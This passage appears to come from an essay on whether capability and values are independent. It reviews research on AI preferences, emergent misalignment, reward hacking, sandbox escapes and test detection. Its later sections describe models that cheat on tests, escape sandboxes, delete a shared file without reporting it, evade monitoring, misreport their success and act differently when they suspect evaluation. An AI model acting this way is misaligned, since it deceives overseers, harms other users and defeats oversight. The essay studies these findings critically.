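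Descendants are a more serious danger. A singleton that spreads across many stars has to rely on distant helpers, and competition could begin again among them. Carlsmith points out that selection happens at many levels at once, so a singleton would have to prevent it inside its own organisation as well as outside. Accurate copying would help, as would a rule that helpers must stop any other helpers that start working for themselves, but neither would be perfect. An agent that expanded slowly, or not at all, would find control easier but would leave more room for other agents.

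One member of Carlsmith's audience asked what would happen if a civilisation that had limited competition at home met an alien one that hadn't. Carlsmith answered that the first would lose or be drawn into wasteful arms races, though he suspects that life is so rare that no other civilisation is within reach.

Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require some limits on competition, at least on locust-like agents, but warns that enforcing limits could lead to stagnation or tyranny. He mentions bans on creating such agents and restrictions on space colonisation, reproduction and military power.

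### Simple and numerous competitors

If no singleton forms, the agents that win might not be especially intelligent. When a reader offered ants as a counterexample, lumpenspace replied that humans could change ants' surroundings faster than the ants could adapt. That is a good answer for ants, which evolve slowly and can't take useful genes directly from other species, but it is less convincing for small programs, which could change much faster.

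Simple things also sometimes defeat intelligent ones without trying to control anything. Viruses kill people, for example, as Carlsmith acknowledged when an audience member doubted that locusts would have to be intelligent. The questioner suggested that a superintelligence might release a mindless blight in every galaxy it reached, if that was the quickest way to use up the resources. Carlsmith thought such a blight was possible but would probably need intelligence eventually if it had to fight clever opponents or solve new problems.

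Hanson's model gives one reason to think that large numbers of cheap competitors won't always win. Suppose only one in a trillion simple probes survives a journey. If a tougher probe can travel twice as far at the same risk, about one in a million will survive the original journey, because it is as risky for them as half the distance is for simple probes. Doubling the range again raises the figure to one in a thousand. A civilisation should therefore be willing to pay up to a million times as much for a probe with double the original range as for a simple one. The cheapest and most numerous probes would do badly in this race, though the extra money might go on shielding instead of intelligence.

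If simple replicators did win, they would be a problem for both sides of the debate. Land and lumpenspace would be wrong that competition favours intelligence, and a paperclip maximiser would be no more likely to survive than an agent that loved thinking. But there may not be a single winner. Carlsmith gives the example of a shark, which beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land. Competitors can also form a loop, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A swarm of simple probes might take empty space quickly but lose a well-defended star system to a cleverer opponent that wanted the metal for paperclips.

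## What do trained AI systems show about values and capability?

The arguments about competition concern agents that nobody has built. But companies have trained a long series of increasingly capable AI systems, and researchers can measure whether the preferences and behavior of these systems vary with capability. Because the measurements cover only systems that people have built, researchers can't use them to determine which other minds are possible.

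The weak form of the thesis needs only one suitable design, so it could be true even if every trained system were kind. To test the strong form, researchers would have to train systems with equal resources and different goals, then check whether any goal made a system less capable. Most existing evidence concerns only the part of the selection claim about which goals training produces. The studies don't follow agents through long periods of self-modification and competition.

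Nearly all these systems are large language models. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text (pre-training), then fine-tune it on examples, ratings and tasks to make it a useful assistant. The same process produces both the model's abilities and whatever values it has, so it is hard to tell whether one causes the other.

### Do preferences become more consistent and more alike?

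In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The model had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked about each pair several times and in both orders, then used the answers to estimate the probability that the model would prefer one outcome to the other.

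They then looked for a utility function that would explain the choices. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the first about 84% of the time. The better these numbers predict a model's choices, the more it resembles an agent with a utility function.

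The fit improved with capability, which Mazeika and colleagues measured by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. More capable models also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. Random choices would make a quarter of all sets of three outcomes circular, but for the largest models the figure was below 1%. More capable models also valued gambles closer to their expected utility. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the best models named their highest-rated option more than 60% of the time.

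The models' preferences also became more alike as capability rose. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this happens because large models learn from much of the same text. More capable models would learn that shared text more thoroughly, so their preferences would agree more. If this explanation is right, the convergence doesn't show that intelligence itself leads to particular goals.

Some of the preferences also make moral insight an unlikely explanation, because a mind discovering objective moral truths would presumably not arrive at them. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, implicitly valued one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American ones, and it put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

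The method has several weaknesses. MMLU and the preference test both use multiple-choice questions, so a model that handles the format badly will do badly on both, whatever its values. Averaging over the two orders makes a model that always answers "A" look perfectly indifferent. Some of the apparent growth in coherence may therefore come from models getting better at taking the test. Forcing a choice also hides cases where a model would otherwise decline to rank two outcomes, such as deaths in two countries.

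A consistent ranking may not reflect the model's own preferences. A system that predicted which outcome a typical writer would prefer would also give consistent answers, and a better predictor would be more consistent. Mazeika and colleagues partly address this by showing that they can read the utilities from the model's internal activity, and can do so more accurately in larger models. But a model could store information about what people value in the same way. The open questions are better evidence because they test whether the ranking predicts other answers, though they don't test whether it predicts actions.

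Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to rank futures in which the model's own preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models were more averse to reversals of their strongest preferences. This recalls the argument that agents will protect their goals, but the researchers say it doesn't show that present models resist being changed.

They also trained a model to match the preferences of a simulated assembly of citizens based on US census data. Its political bias fell, and the change carried over to situations outside the training examples. This is slightly relevant to the strong form, since it suggests that developers can change a model's preferences without rebuilding it from scratch. A proper test would compare many sets of preferences and measure how each affected the model's other abilities.

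The study's main results bear on the selection claim because they suggest that current training produces a fairly narrow range of preferences, not arbitrary ones. They also fit Taylor's expectation that more intelligent agents will have more coherent preferences, though her obliqueness thesis doesn't predict that those agents will all agree.

### Narrow training can change broad conduct

Changing one of a language model's values can change others, which might not happen if values were a separate part of the model. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. The resulting model also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. On a selected set of open questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AIs should enslave humans, while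 the original model almost never did.

In a control experiment, the user asked for the insecure code for a computer security class. The code was just as flawed, but the broad change didn't appear. In the original experiment, the model seems to have learned something about what kind of assistant would secretly write bad code and applied it elsewhere.

Later experiments found similar effects with other kinds of training. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner et al., 2025) reports the effect in models trained on bad medical advice, some as small as half a billion parameters, so it doesn't require great capability. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes Anthropic research, published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misconduct.

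The effect is uneven, so a fine-tuned model may give a shocking answer to one question and a decent answer to the next. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could predict which questions it would later answer badly. They also varied the training schedule to find a way to teach the narrow task without the broad change, but found no strong case of a model that learned the task equally well and behaved better in general.

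These experiments give modest support to the idea that capability doesn't fix values. Training on six thousand examples, a tiny addition to the training that gave GPT-4o its abilities, changed its behaviour a great deal. The experiments are less favourable to the idea that a developer can set a model's goals freely. In these models, one bad behaviour tends to bring others with it, so some combinations of values are probably much easier to train than others. This matters for the selection claim, but the weak form allows for it, and the strong form concerns how well an agent can pursue a goal, not how hard the goal is to instil.

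### Wrong goals or random mistakes?

Both sides of the debate usually imagine an AI that reliably pursues something. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether the failures of real models look like that. A model might fail by consistently doing the wrong thing, or by doing different things each time. They separated the two with a standard formula:

error = bias² + variance.

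Suppose two faulty machines are each meant to make 100 paperclips a day. The first always makes 90, so its squared bias is 100 and its variance is zero. The second makes 90 on half of all days and 110 on the other half, so its average is correct, its bias is zero and its variance is 100. Both machines have the same total error, but only the first behaves as if it had a different target. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as variance divided by total error, which is 0 for the first machine and 1 for the second.

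The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of models science questions, general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. Models reason longer partly because some questions are harder, so the researchers also split the answers to each question at the median length. The longer answers were more incoherent even though their average accuracy was similar.

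Size had a mixed effect on coherence. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more coherent on easy questions but equally or less coherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models came closer to the target overall, but bias fell faster than variance, meaning that the models learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

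Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so a model can be more incoherent but less erratic in absolute terms. If a small model has a squared bias of 80 and a variance of 20, its incoherence is 20%. A larger model with 10 of each has an incoherence of 50%, even though its bias and variance are both lower.

The study is consistent with the finding that larger models have more coherent preferences, because the two measure different things. Mazeika and colleagues asked for a single letter, while Hägele and colleagues looked at mistakes made during extended work. For comparison, a chess player can want to win every game and still make unpredictable blunders, particularly in long and difficult games.

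Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. This conclusion goes somewhat beyond their evidence. Their tasks had clear correct answers and, they believe, no serious mismatch between what the training rewarded and what its designers intended. They warn that such a mismatch, where it exists, could come to account for most of the error as models improve. Averaging 32 answers to the same question cut the variance to about a thirty-second without affecting the bias, so systems that check their own work could be much more coherent, but an agent acting in the world can't always undo a step and try again. The commercial models in the study date from 2025, and newer ones are far more capable.

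The results give no reason to doubt the weak form, since an agent with any goal can make random mistakes. But the selection claim assumes that training produces agents with a definite terminal goal, and that seems doubtful for the models in this study, at least during long tasks.

### Cheating in the models of 2026

Much recent research measures reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports how often 20 models cheated across 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The table gives the results that Gray Swan and Faisal report for some of the models.

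| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Leading models released within weeks of each other had quite different rates. The uncertainty is large (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so the order of the best few may not mean much. But chance can't plausibly explain the difference between 1% and 50%.

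The two Opus models are useful to compare because the same company made both. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes it as an upgrade to Opus 5, with gains in programming, mathematics and long professional tasks. Opus 5.5 also cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5, so in this case, at least, greater capability came with better conduct.

Other tests show no general trend. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models cybersecurity tasks in which they must find a hidden string of characters without breaking certain rules. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat, and more capable models were neither clearly better nor clearly worse. The institute infers that cheating depends substantially on a model's training techniques as well as its raw capability. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI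 model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI tested five models and that GPT-5.4 cheated in about 14% of cases. Five models are too few to rule out a trend, since a correlation of at least 0.8 in either direction would appear by chance about one time in ten.

Cheating can also distort the measure of capability. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Without any instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. Some models' scores were up to five times too high. Comparing cheating with scores on the same test would therefore show that higher-scoring models cheat more, partly because cheating raised their scores.

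Anthropic's models also became much less likely to reach outside a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Help Net Security (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that in tests with a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used outside files or passwords in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, notes that the new model is also better at finding security flaws, which should make escaping easier.

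Mythos 5.2 is more capable in other ways too. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged it "a substantial step above Fable 5.1" on tasks with checkable answers. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so METR was effectively comparing Mythos 5.2 with Mythos 5.1.

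These comparisons are evidence against the idea that more capable models inevitably behave worse. But they don't show that capability by itself makes models behave better. Developers were trying to reduce cheating and sandbox escapes while they made the models more capable, and the comparisons can't separate the effects of the two.

Cheating is also better evidence of how a model chooses its means than of its terminal goals. Anthropic reports rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety checks or overstated what a user had authorised, and says the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. An agent with good terminal goals might cheat if it thought the rules were unimportant. Good behaviour doesn't prove that an agent has good goals either, because it might behave well only to avoid being caught.

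In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their sandbox and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. They used considerable skill for a trivial end, as the weak form would lead us to expect. But the testers had set the task, and nobody knows whether the agents had a terminal goal or, if they did, whether it was a high score. So the incident is also poor evidence for or against a prediction by lumpenspace, who doubts that more capable models will keep their literal training targets as their understanding of the world changes.

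### How much depends on the situation?

The same model can behave very differently depending on what it has just seen. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could see a record of their teammates' submissions. When that record was empty and agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

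The effect carried over to new problems. When agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat were given a different problem and an empty record, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had seen only an empty record. Rejecting a cheat offered limited protection, since 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one.

Instructions can greatly reduce cheating. Kouremetis reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% by telling 22 models in increasingly strict terms not to cheat. Eight of the 22 still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four cheated more in response to an instruction meant to stop them.

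So a cheating rate describes a model in a particular situation. In Vaid's experiments, the rate changed from 33% to 94% while the models' underlying abilities stayed the same. That change is about as large as the gap between the best and worst models in Gray Swan's experiments. Cheating rates are probably a poor measure of terminal goals, in which case these tests provide little evidence about whether goals last, as the selection claim holds. Otherwise, the models' terminal goals are easy to disturb, which would count against that part of the claim.

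### When a model suspects a test

A model may also behave better because it detects that it is being tested, giving the answers evaluators expect instead of acting as it would in ordinary use. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its newer models can often detect such tests.

This is a serious problem for the comparison between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and that Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a separate UK government test in which an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

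The fall from 39% to 3.1% doesn't, by itself, show whether Mythos 5.2 has better values than Mythos 5 or is better at recognising tests. Suppose Mythos 5.2 had the same tendency to leave its sandbox as Mythos 5, but never did so when it suspected a test. If it suspected one in 92% of scenarios, it would leave the sandbox in 39% of the remaining 8%, or 3.1% of the total, which is the rate Anthropic observed. The calculation doesn't show that this happened, because Mythos 5 may have suspected tests too, and a model can mention the possibility of a test without changing what it does.

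If safety training has improved the model's values, developers have more control over an AI's goals than pessimists fear, but if the model behaves well only when it suspects a test, greater capability has made its values harder to see. The weak form of the orthogonality thesis is compatible with both explanations.

Evidence from ordinary use avoids some of this difficulty, since a model has less reason to suspect it is being tested. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real programming sessions. An AI agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of them and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent claimed to have converted a set of tests after deleting one it had failed to convert.

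Anthropic reports a much lower figure for Mythos 5.1, with the misconduct it describes appearing in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored inside the company. This figure counts responses rather than sessions, which makes the gap look larger than it is. If every session had 100 responses and each bad session had one bad response, misconduct in 2% of sessions would mean misconduct in only 0.02% of responses. The studies also covered different models and counted different kinds of misconduct, so they can't show whether more capable models behave better in ordinary use. They do show that some misconduct continues outside tests. AISI's results suggest that asking the models about it won't reveal all of it, since models asked about their attempts to cheat described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.
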